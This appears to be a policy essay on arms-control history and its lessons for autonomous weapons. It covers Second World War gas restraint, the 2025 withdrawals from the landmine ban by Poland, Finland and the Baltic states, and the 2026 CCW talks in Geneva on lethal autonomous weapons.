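Germany, Britain, France, Italy and the Soviet Union had joined the ban by 1930, and all had the means to wage gas warfare. Apart from a few small or disputed incidents, they did not use gas against each other on the battlefield between 1939 and 1945. Germany refrained even though it had developed nerve gases, including sarin, that its enemies did not have.

The German state did use gas to murder prisoners, killing more than two million people, the great majority of them Jews, in gas chambers and sealed vans. The University of Texas at Austin's *The Military Conflict* describes how some camps used carbon monoxide, while others, including Auschwitz and Mauthausen, used hydrogen cyanide under the brand name Zyklon B. German scientists also tested chemical weapons on inmates of Sachsenhausen, Natzweiler and Neuengamme, as Schmaltz's *Chemical Weapons Research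 on Soldiers and Concentration Camp Inmates in Nazi Germany* describes. The Protocol's logic did not apply to these killings and experiments, because it concerned weapons that states at war might use on each other and relied on the victim's ability to retaliate.

### Why the armies held back

Low military value is the least convincing explanation. Gas worked in Ethiopia and at Ichang, and Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, point out that armed forces assessed it favourably many times. Its value depended heavily on the target. Troops with masks and training could keep fighting, though more slowly, and Britain had already issued tens of millions of masks to civilians when war broke out.

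Masks also made the threat of reply more effective. Suppose that gas is worth B to an attacker if the victims are unprotected, and that masks and training remove a share m of this benefit. A reply in kind would cost the attacker R and comes with probability r. Using gas first then pays only if

(1 − m)B > rR

If the benefit of a gas attack (B) is 10 and the harm from a reply (R) is 20, an attacker facing unprotected troops will hold back only if it thinks the chance of a reply is above 50%. If masks remove 80% of the benefit, any chance above 10% is enough. In Ethiopia, both the protection from masks (m) and the chance of a reply (r) were close to zero, so neither restrained Italy.

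There is good evidence that governments feared retaliation. In May 1942 Winston Churchill publicly threatened to gas German cities if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union. Tojo Hideki, Japan's wartime prime minister, told American interrogators in 1946 that using gas would have been a mistake because American industry was so much larger. The strongest evidence is a change in Japanese orders. In July 1940 Emperor Hirohito approved a request to authorise gas in southern China. A year later, when troops moved into southern French Indochina, the army chief of staff explicitly forbade it. The history excerpted in Far Outliers' *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005) presumes that the high command did not want to provoke Western countries that could retaliate in kind.

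The Protocol restrained the British government less firmly than its wording suggests. In 1940 Britain prepared to use gas on its own beaches against a German landing, whether or not the Germans had used it first. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of a book on Allied gas policy, therefore overstates the case when it says that enemy use would always be the trigger for Western use. In July 1944 Churchill, who thought moral objections absurd, asked the military chiefs to study a gas attack on Germany. They advised against it, partly because Germany could reply. The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War* likens the result to the later nuclear standoff, with neither side confident of winning a chemical war.

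Mistaken intelligence probably helped deter Germany from using nerve gas. In 1943 the chemist Otto Ambros reportedly advised Hitler that the Allies could probably make it too, and in larger quantities. The Allies had none, and learned of the German nerve gases only near the end of the war. Overestimating an enemy can also encourage a build-up, as when Soviet officials who wrongly believed in an American anthrax programme expanded their own.

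It is harder to judge how much leaders' personal aversion to gas mattered. Roosevelt detested gas and promised in 1943 that the United States would not use it first. Hitler was injured by gas in 1918, and the University of Texas at Austin lists this among several speculative reasons for Germany's restraint. But his regime built gas chambers, so he had no general objection to killing people with gas.

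Fear of retaliation cannot explain every decision not to use gas. Price and Tannenwald's best counterexample is the Pacific war, where the United States did not use gas against Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels, although it would have been highly effective and, in their account, Japan was in no position to retaliate. Fear of retaliation may still partly explain this, because Japan could have attacked America's Chinese allies. According to *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II*, American gas policy reflected the alliance that controlled it. American restraint was also weakening by mid-1945, when George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, was willing to consider gas, and the war ended before it was clear whether that restraint would last.

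Price and Tannenwald write that most historians combine three causes: warnings of retaliation, revulsion backed by public opinion and the Protocol, and armed forces that were not ready for gas warfare. They give more weight to revulsion than many of those historians do, arguing that armies were unready largely because law and public feeling had kept gas from becoming an ordinary weapon. Fear of retaliation did not stop either side from firebombing cities, and Price and Tannenwald argue that governments dreaded retaliation with gas much more because they had already marked gas as a line not to cross. According to the publisher's summary of Dorsey's *Holding Their Breath*, neither experts nor the public saw gas as obsolete or taboo, but arms control still worked "for various reasons".

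Comparing Europe, Ethiopia and China cannot settle this dispute, because the possible causes occur together. The Ethiopians and most Chinese troops lacked adequate masks and could not reply in kind, but they were also outside the group of powers whose opinion counted most. The preamble to the *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* (1925) appeals to "the general opinion of the civilized world", and according to Duck of Minerva's *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013), other governments more quietly tolerated gas attacks outside the industrialised world. The Japanese order on Indochina fits either explanation, because the opponents it protected were both Western and well armed. Still, the treaty alone was little help to a victim with neither masks nor gas.

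### A right of reply for AI weapons

A treaty on weaponised AI could copy the British reservations and let a member use a banned weapon against an enemy that used it first or had never joined. This would make joining less risky for a state with a hostile neighbour outside the treaty. Without such a clause, a member that feels threatened can only keep to the limit or withdraw, as several countries have done with the landmine ban.

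To back a ban with the threat of reply, a member could keep targeting software in reserve and load it onto its drones within hours of an attack. Gas was much harder to hold ready. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship in the Italian port of Bari that was secretly carrying mustard bombs in case the Allies needed to reply, and the gas killed more than 80 servicemen. However, targeting software needs frequent testing against new camouflage and jamming, so a credible reserve would require a permanent development programme. This would in effect be matching, and a rival could not easily tell whether the programme was for a reply or a first strike.

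Establishing who had broken the rule would also be harder. Mustard gas left burns, shell fragments and chemical residue, yet outside observers took months to confirm its use in China. The wreckage of a drone may show that it carried a capable chip without showing whether a person approved the target. If the clause also covered an enemy's allies, as Britain's did, one disputed incident could free a whole coalition from the rule. A government that wanted to escape the rule could invent an incident, much as Italy used the Ethiopians' bullets as an excuse.

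Armies already use AI, which is a serious obstacle to a similar ban but not necessarily a decisive one. Armies used gas daily on the Western Front in 1918, and governments agreed to ban it seven years later. But most armies had little reason to keep using gas in peacetime, whereas they are building AI into drones, sensors and planning tools that they use all the time. A threat to start using something does not deter an enemy if both sides already use it. The threatened reply must also do harm that ordinary weapons do not. A state that attacks radar stations with autonomous drones loses little if the enemy responds with autonomous drones instead of missiles.

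A right of reply would better suit a narrower rule, limited to acts that outsiders can see and both sides would dread. A ban on releasing large numbers of autonomous weapons to hunt people in a city might qualify, since outsiders could recognise the attack without seeing the code. But a reply in kind would kill civilians, and the general law of war forbids attacks on civilians even when a state has made a reservation to one treaty. A member state would have to threaten a different response, such as strikes on the launch sites.

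The threat of reply would not deter an armed group that has no cities or launch sites to lose, or an attacker who expects to stay anonymous. Protection does not depend on knowing who the attacker is. A gas mask worked equally well against a party to the Protocol and a state that had never signed it, as does a drone interceptor or a patched computer network today. Defenders would do better to pay for protection first and treat the right of reply as a supplement.

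## Landmines: members that left because a neighbour never joined

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, even in response to an enemy's use of them. Each party promises "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer such mines, or to help anyone else do so. The text in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, from the UN's mine clearance service, UNMAS, also rules out reservations, so a member cannot copy Britain's 1930 condition on gas and keep mines for use against an enemy that has them. Five governments decided in 2025 to leave the treaty, and Ukraine, a sixth member, tried to suspend it while at war.

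The ban covers mines designed to explode when a person approaches or touches them. Mines meant for vehicles remain legal, and so do charges that a soldier sets off by hand. New members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten years to clear their minefields, and they must report on both every year. If members suspect a breach, a majority of those voting can send up to nine experts to investigate.

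Article 20 lets any party withdraw if it notifies the other parties, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and explains its reasons in full. The withdrawal takes effect six months later or, if the state is in an armed conflict at that point, when the conflict ends.

### The states outside

Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* counted 166 parties to the Mine Ban Treaty and 31 states outside it. The American Society of International Law notes that China, India, Israel and the United States are among the non-parties. Russia never joined either. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines has for some years estimated that Russia holds about 26.5 million anti-personnel mines, the largest stock in the world, and that all non-parties together hold roughly 45 million. Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines.

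Non-parties do not all behave alike. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) recounts that President Bill Clinton championed a ban early on but kept the United States out because of the Korean peninsula. For years afterwards the United States made no new mines, used them in a single incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and paid more than any other country for mine clearance. This restraint depended on who was president. Joe Biden tightened the policy in 2022, then agreed in late 2024 to send mines to Ukraine. In December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cancelled the 2022 policy and ordered a new one without geographic limits.

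### Five withdrawals

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. Two weeks later Finland's prime minister announced that Finland also intended to leave. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026.

The four ministers said that security on NATO's eastern flank had "fundamentally deteriorated" and that threats to members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown, according to ABC News' *Poland and Baltic states recommend leaving antipersonnel land mine treaty*. They wanted to give their forces a wider choice of weapons and to show Moscow that they would use "every necessary measure" to defend their territory. The military argument for mines is that the Baltic states have small armies and little room to retreat. Mines slow attacking infantry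 and make it harder for enemy engineers to clear a path through anti-tank mines, which gives reinforcements time to arrive.

Their plans since then differ widely:

- Lithuania intends to spend around €500 million on anti-tank and anti-personnel mines over the coming decades, and hopes to export some, as Brussels Signal (2025) reported.
- Poland's procurement agency has started to consult manufacturers about buying well over ten million anti-personnel mines for East Shield, its border fortification programme, according to Geekweek's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony*. As a party to the treaty, Poland had destroyed about one million.
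- Finland planned to start training conscripts to use the mines in 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted*.
- Estonia's defence minister said in March 2025 that the country had no plans to develop, stockpile or use them, so at that point it was leaving only to have the option.

Progress has been slow. Teige (2026), in *Forcit Eyes Mine Production in Poland*, reports that the Finnish manufacturer Forcit signed a memorandum with a Polish group on 1 December 2026 about making mines in Poland, but that the investment still depends on first orders and financing. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) names the countries where *Landmine Monitor 2026* found new mine use, and none of the five states that left is among them.

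Lithuania had already left another treaty, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. It bans bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives, some of which fail to go off and later act like mines. Lithuania was the only one of the five that had joined it. It gave notice in September 2024, and on 6 March 2025 became the first state to leave. Its government argued that the weapons are effective against massed troops, and that Russia was using them in Ukraine while Lithuania had barred itself from doing so.

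### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty

Ukraine could not follow its neighbours out of the Ottawa Convention while at war with Russia, because its withdrawal would take effect only after the war. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. By then it was receiving American mines, and the UN reported indications of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025, including mines apparently dropped by drones.

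The Ottawa Convention does not mention suspension. Ukraine can argue that general treaty law fills the gap, since Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. But that article requires a change the parties did not foresee, and the drafters of the Ottawa Convention clearly foresaw war, because they wrote a rule to keep members from leaving during one. That rule would achieve almost nothing if a member could suspend its duties for the same period.

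The other parties took this view at their meeting in December 2025, and their final report stated that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation". Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among the states that sent formal objections to the UN, according to *States Parties Affirm*, a statement by the Norwegian mine clearance charity NPA. In PAX's *Joint Statement on Ukraine's Unlawful Suspension of the Mine Ban Treaty*, campaigners warn that the suspension could weaken respect for any part of the law of war during any conflict. The legal case against Ukraine is strong, but the parties had no practical way to make Ukraine comply, and Ukraine did not attend the meeting.

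### The dispute over leaving

Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch accused the five governments of putting "their own civilians at risk", in *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). *Landmine Monitor 2026* recorded at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and unexploded ordnance in 2025, 10% more than in 2024 and the most since 2020, according to the Mines Advisory Group's summary, *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). At least 1,955 of them died, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). Civilians made up 84% of the casualties, and about half of those civilians were children.

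Half of these casualties occurred in Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), where families were returning home after a civil war. The figures also include people hurt by other abandoned explosives. They are good evidence of what happens when armies and militias scatter mines without records, but weaker evidence of what would happen with fenced minefields along a Finnish border. European Interest's *Finland withdraws from Ottawa Convention to enhance its defence capabilities* reports that Finland has promised to keep to the law of war and to go on supporting mine clearance abroad. All five states also remain parties to a 1996 protocol to the CCW, which requires armies to fence, mark and monitor hand-laid anti-personnel mines unless the mines disable themselves, though an army retreating under fire may not manage this.

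Critics also doubt that anti-personnel mines are much use. Stohl, in *Undermining a Landmark Landmine Convention*, considers it highly unlikely that leaving will bring a significant military advantage. Supporters of the withdrawals point to Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, which stalled partly because of dense Russian minefields. Those fields also contained large numbers of anti-tank mines, which every party to the Ottawa Convention may own. The 2023 fighting therefore does not show how much anti-personnel mines add to a barrier of legal mines.

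The withdrawals may also weaken other treaties. INEW's *Statement on Proposed Mine Ban Treaty Withdrawal from Humanitarian Disarmament Campaigns*, from a group of campaign coalitions, says they threaten decades of progress in disarmament. The ministers recommended leaving the mine ban less than two weeks after Lithuania's exit from the cluster munitions treaty took effect, which is consistent with one withdrawal encouraging another. But fear of Russia could instead explain both decisions. The diplomatic penalty for leaving was mild. The remaining parties expressed "regret" and called the exits a setback, and New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak.

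### Why the ban weakened at one border

Leaving a treaty lawfully involves no risk of detection, so the decision is simpler than the one a secret cheat faces. Let q be the chance, in a government's own estimate, of a land war with a non-party. Let V be the value of the banned weapon in that war, and C the cost of leaving, including diplomatic damage and future harm to civilians. The government gains by leaving if

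qV > C

If V is 50 and C is 2, the threshold is 4%. A government that put the risk of invasion at 1% would stay, but it would leave if it raised its estimate to 10%, even if its view of mines had not changed. Portugal has no hostile neighbour, so its q is close to zero and it loses almost nothing by keeping the ban. The five also left as a group, which probably reduced C for each of them. If C falls from 2 to 1, the threshold drops to 2%.

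The timing supports this explanation. Finland and Poland joined the treaty in 2012 even though Russia had been outside it since 1997. They left after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made them more afraid of an attack.

A state that borders a feared non-party may still join the treaty or stay in it. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in. Its border is short and remote, which lowers V, and it hosted the final negotiations in Oslo in 1997, which probably raises C. Lebanon's neighbour Israel is a non-party, but Lebanon joined in 2026 during a conflict on its own territory, as NPA's *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) notes. After Lebanon's accession and the five withdrawals, the treaty has 162 parties, so it is still very widely accepted.

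Even if Russia had joined, the five would probably still have left. A Russian mine on Russian soil does not threaten Lithuania, and a Lithuanian mine would not neutralise it. The five mainly wanted mines to offset Russia's larger army, which would worry them even if it had no mines. Their purpose was therefore closer to protection than to matching Russia, although they are acquiring a weapon that Russia has. A treaty that removes a cheap defence from small states may lose members that border a strong and hostile power, whether or not that power has signed.

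### The problem with exit clauses

The wartime rule in Article 20 is meant to hold members to the ban when they are most tempted to break it, but it also gives a government that fears war a reason to leave early. Suppose a government sees a 10% chance of war each year. If it gives notice today, there is about a 5% chance that war will start within the six-month notice period and keep it in the treaty until the fighting ends. With two years' notice the chance would be 19%, so a longer notice period could push such governments to leave even sooner. Ukraine waited too long to leave lawfully, and its neighbours saw the consequences.

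But removing the wartime rule would let members drop the ban just when civilians needed it. A compromise would let a member invaded by a non-party suspend part of a treaty, but keep stricter duties in force, such as recording where it lays each mine and clearing the area afterwards. This would have given Ukraine a lawful option with some protection for civilians. Like Britain's gas reservations, it would also lead governments to argue about who had attacked whom. The 1996 protocol is a simpler safeguard because it is a separate treaty, so a state that leaves the full ban still has minimum rules to follow.

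### From mines to software

Russia and the United States have stayed outside the mine ban and also oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons. The states that border Russia would therefore face a similar and probably harder choice under an AI treaty, since Russia already uses AI-guided drones in Ukraine. Like mines, autonomous weapons appeal to small armies because they can hold ground with fewer soldiers.

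Neighbours would get much less warning of new weapons when a state left an AI treaty than when it left the landmine treaty. Forcit was still waiting for Polish orders more than nine months after Poland's withdrawal, and once mines are produced, an army still has to lay them. Drones and artillery can scatter some types in minutes, but a long barrier takes far more work and is visible. A state leaving an AI treaty could write and test software in secret during the notice period, then use it to convert thousands of legal drones on the day its withdrawal took effect. Its neighbours would learn of its intentions from the six months' notice but have little time to prepare.

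Withdrawals from an AI treaty could also spread further than withdrawals from the landmine ban. A mine in a Lithuanian forest harms Russian soldiers only if they invade, so Russia has little reason to respond to it, and Lithuania's other neighbours have none. But autonomous drones can cross a border, so if one member left the treaty to build them, nearby members might see a new threat and leave too, even if the first state built them for defence.

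Evidence of harm from AI weapons would also be harder to collect. Mines remain in the ground for decades, and campaigners built support for the ban by counting the people mines had maimed. A drone usually destroys itself or runs out of power, which is better for civilians after a war. But investigators may be unable to tell whether software chose the target, so an AI treaty might never have casualty figures like those in *Landmine Monitor*.

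The members of an AI treaty could do more to keep states on a dangerous border from leaving. The Ottawa Convention entitles its parties to seek help with clearing mines, destroying stocks and caring for victims, but offers them nothing to replace the defence they give up. The 1993 chemical weapons treaty goes further by letting a member that faces a chemical attack ask the others for protective equipment and medical treatment. A similar promise of drone interceptors, jammers and legal anti-tank mines would reduce V for the most exposed members. States far from the danger, which give up very little under the ban at present, would then take on part of its burden.

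## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The governments on Russia's border that wanted anti-personnel mines back had to leave the treaty that bans them. No such treaty exists for autonomous weapons, and the states that oppose one have so far prevented it. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, and every decision there needs the agreement of Israel, Russia and the United States, which all reject binding rules. In November 2026 the parties put off deciding whether to have a binding treaty.

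### How consensus lets one state block a rule

The talks began with three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them, which has met every year since. In 2023 they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This meant diplomats could draft parts of a possible agreement without assuming it would be a treaty.

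The CCW is a framework with five protocols, each on a particular type of weapon, such as mines or blinding lasers. Each state chooses which protocols to accept, so Russia could let other states adopt a sixth, on autonomous weapons, and then decline to join it.

A state that would not join a protocol still has reasons to block it. Campaigners could judge the state's attacks by the protocol's rules anyway. Allies and suppliers that did join might refuse to help with banned weapons, and the rules might in time become customary law. Blocking the protocol also leaves the state's rivals free to build the same weapons, but it presumably finds that acceptable.

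The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a proposal. If each party had a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others, a proposal would pass only 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁸). Real objections are far more predictable, because the same few governments make most of them. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the CCW has gradually gone from "an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible". Many other UN bodies can settle disputes by majority vote. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but supporters of the process describe the rule the same way.

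The rule covers procedure as well as substance, so a state can stop a meeting before it reaches the subject. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how Russia refused in November 2024 to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers, so the parties had to meet informally. Two years later, in the week before the review conference, Russia set similar conditions at the annual meetings on mines and on explosive remnants of war, and both ended without adopting an agenda.

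Russia's main target was the European Union, an observer that had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. A Russian representative complained that the EU "continued to abuse its status as an observer". Under the conditions, observers would have to speak in one slot at the end of the day, in a "non-politicised manner", and the whole slot would stop if any party reported a breach. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The United States also objected to the conditions, so it does not always work with Russia, even though both governments oppose binding rules.

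### Votes in the General Assembly

No state has a veto in the General Assembly, and votes there have gone very differently. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 80/57, on lethal autonomous weapons, by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The same month, five states voted against a separate resolution on wider military uses of AI, such as intelligence analysis and planning. In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, where all members vote on disarmament before the full Assembly does, took up autonomous weapons again. *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, reports the number in favour.

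Support has hardly changed in a year, but it was already almost as high as it could go. Supporting the resolutions is also easy because they are not binding.

Counts of the states that want binding rules are more informative. According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), just over 40 states favoured moving to negotiations when the expert group opened its first session of 2026, and more than 70 did by the end of that week. A group of African states accounted for part of the increase. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts the number at 98 halfway through the November conference. Jurist describes these 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument.

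If all 98 states are parties to the CCW, they make up 77% of its members, more than the two-thirds that many treaty conferences require. The gap between 98 and 164 is partly due to membership, because about a third of UN members do not belong to the CCW. But it also includes governments that will vote for a resolution but are undecided about a treaty, so the General Assembly figures are not a forecast of how many would join one.

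### The summit in A Coruña

Governments can now find it hard to agree even on a non-binding text. In February 2026, 85 governments attended the third REAIM summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, but only 35 endorsed its non-binding declaration, which affirms that people are responsible for AI-powered weapons and encourages clear chains of command. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine endorsed it, while China and the United States did not. About 60 governments, including the United States, had endorsed the previous summit's text in Seoul in 2024.

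The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to limit themselves while their adversaries went ahead. The term comes from game theory. Suppose two states each decide whether to build a weapon. Each scores 3 if both refrain, 1 if both build, 4 if it alone builds and 0 if it alone refrains. Whatever the other state does, each scores higher by building: 4 instead of 3 if the other refrains, and 1 instead of 0 if the other builds. Both therefore build and score 1, although both would have scored 3 by refraining.

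A treaty can solve this between its members. If the penalty for breaking it is 2 points, a state that cheats on a compliant partner scores 2, less than the 3 it would get by complying. But the treaty leaves a member worse off against an outsider that builds anyway. That member scores 0 if it complies and −1 if it cheats, when it could have scored 1 by staying out. Brekelmans's remark only partly explains the low number of signatures, because the declaration had no penalties and allowed governments to keep building. Some governments may have feared that a modest text would become the basis for a stricter one.

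The summits and the Geneva talks have also been largely separate. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) warned that states might be missing a chance to align discussions of autonomous weapons with those on military AI more broadly. A treaty that covers only weapons would leave out tools such as Israel's Habsora.

### The Seventh Review Conference

Review conferences are the large CCW meetings, held about every five years, at which the parties can decide to negotiate a new protocol. The expert group's report was supposed to prepare for the November conference. On 4 September, the last day of the group's work, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that opposition from the United States and Russia had put any agreement in doubt. The group did adopt a report by consensus that day. According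 to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, after which the report no longer referred to design and development, ethical considerations, or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked its agenda over the observers, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. Governments had come with very different ideas of what to do next. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) describes most of them:

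- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted to negotiate a binding protocol. The chair proposed doing so within two years, and about a dozen states preferred one year.
- Britain, France and Germany proposed negotiations on an instrument that might or might not be binding.
- The United States proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement.
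- Israel opposed binding rules. Russia did not announce a position beforehand, but had resisted such rules in the past.

China's position is less clear. In a 2022 paper to the expert group, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human intervention throughout, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must meet all five criteria, as the wording suggests, the ban would cover almost no weapons that an army would want to buy. China, Iran and Israel abstained on the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023. Ukraine endorsed the A Coruña declaration, but it is fighting an enemy that uses AI-guided drones and has reason to be wary of a limit that Russia would not accept.

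The two-year proposal had a clear majority early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how it was then weakened. By Thursday evening its main terms were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, though nobody seemed sure what that meant. After midnight it became a plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same instrument without the presumption. At about two in the morning the text still included the word "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and both were gone by half past three. Russia's head of delegation is said to have had no instructions from Moscow to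 accept negotiations of any kind.

Løvold's employer lobbied for the treaty, and some of these details come from corridor conversations, but the outline matches independent reporting. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) also reports that Russia repeatedly raised objections and proposed small amendments on Friday, and that Russian and American delegates gathered around the Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, as the deadline approached. One diplomat called the positions "very, very entrenched".

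### What the mandate decides

The delegates told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by the end of 2028. This is a small step forward from the 2023 mandate, because the group now has a deadline and must produce a whole instrument instead of a set of elements. A diplomat quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* said that a protocol "remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate". Thöni called the result a "significant step forward", while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty.

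The mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be a treaty and whether it must prohibit anything. According to Jurist, the group will recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework once it has finished drafting. If the group agrees on a protocol, a later meeting of the parties has to adopt it, again by consensus, so Russia or the United States could accept two years of drafting and still block the result.

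A new CCW protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it, so if the talks produced one at the end of 2028, it could not bind anyone before the middle of 2029. Militaries that plan purchases several years ahead should assume that no CCW rule on autonomous weapons will restrain an opponent this decade.

### The objectors' case and the replies

Israel, Russia and the United States argue mainly that the existing law of war is enough. At the November conference Russia also referred to a paper it submitted in 2024, in which it said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States went further in a 2018 paper to the expert group, arguing that automation can protect civilians because more precise weapons with better information could reduce accidental deaths.

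The ICRC replies that the law of war does not deal adequately with the specific risks of these weapons. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), its legal adviser Georgia Hinds says that a commander has to ensure that an attack is lawful, and that "you cannot hold a machine accountable". She also objects on moral grounds to an algorithm making life-and-death decisions at all, and says that better technology cannot fix this.

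Evidence about accuracy could not settle the moral objection, because people who hold it regard the delegation itself as wrong, however well the machine performs. A government that prefers a precise machine to a frightened soldier will not share that objection. The point about responsibility is more open to argument, because both sides accept that commanders remain responsible. They disagree about what a commander must know before launching a weapon that will choose its own target.

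The insistence on removing references to predictability, reliability and traceability from the September report is hard to reconcile with the claim that existing law is sufficient. A commander who has to judge whether an attack will distinguish soldiers from civilians needs a weapon that is predictable and reliable enough to know how it is likely to behave. Traceability lets an investigator check that judgment afterwards. If the law already requires the judgment, mentioning these qualities would have added little to it. More charitably, a government might reasonably refuse a standard that its engineers cannot meet, since nobody can fully explain why a neural network classified an object as a tank. But that objection is about feasibility, and a government that raises it concedes that the present law leaves the question open.

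The fear that rivals would cheat on a treaty or never join it gets less attention in the formal debate than the adequacy of existing law, although it may well matter more to defence ministries. The objection is serious because inspectors can hardly check software, and none of the proposals in Geneva included an inspection system that could solve this. Supporters of a treaty can answer that waiting does not remove the danger either. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, told NPR that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even build, including for criminal groups. A treaty would not bind those groups, but its members could control the sale of the parts and software the groups need.

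The objection about definitions is the weakest of the three, although the September 2026 wording does leave doubtful cases. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that many delegations replied during the drafting that a working definition is enough to begin with, and that it can be broad because falling within it does not make a weapon illegal. A separate section would specify which of the weapons are banned, and another could list exclusions. Treaty writers often work this way. The dispute still matters to countries with missile defences that fire automatically, because they cannot tell whether the exclusions will protect those systems until the exclusions are written.

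### A treaty without the major powers

After the conference, Løvold concluded that states which want rules on AI weapons will have to pursue them elsewhere. Others had expected this. Le Poidevin reported that the Dutch chair of the expert group warned in March 2026 that some countries might seek "a breakaway treaty". In November, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" like those that produced the 1997 landmine ban and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions.

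States can make a treaty without consensus in two main ways. A group of willing governments can call its own conference and invite only states that accept the aim, as Norway and Canada did for the bans on cluster munitions and landmines. Or the General Assembly can adopt a treaty by vote, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. The second method lets reluctant powers take part in the drafting without giving them a veto, and some may join later. China did not vote for the Arms Trade Treaty but joined it in 2020.

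A treaty written this way could contain real prohibitions, since its drafters would not have to satisfy Russia or the United States. The ICRC has recommended since 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the rest. Members could agree not to export such weapons, which would make them somewhat harder for outsiders to obtain. Members would also have a clear standard for their own armies and a basis for objecting when another army ignored it.

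The treaty would not bind Israel, Russia or the United States, and probably not China or India. Those countries include most of the largest producers of military AI. A state that mainly fears one of them would gain little direct benefit from joining. If nine-tenths of the danger Finland faces from autonomous weapons comes from Russia, a treaty without Russia can remove at most the other tenth, while Finland gives up the same weapons as every other member. Finland has just left the landmine ban for a similar reason, and there is little reason to expect Finland, its Baltic neighbours or Ukraine to sign.

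The calculation is different for Brazil or Ireland, because they do not expect a neighbour to invade and most of the states they deal with might join a treaty. A treaty could keep autonomous weapons out of much of Latin America and Africa before armies there come to depend on them. That would be a substantial achievement, though less ambitious than what campaigners usually mean by banning killer robots.

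Britain, France and Germany would matter a great deal to the new treaty, because without them it might consist largely of countries that were never going to build the weapons. All three make advanced weapons, joined the landmine ban, and kept open the possibility of binding rules in Geneva. They also plan to fight alongside American forces, so they would need a clause that allows joint operations with an army outside the treaty, like the one in the cluster munitions convention.

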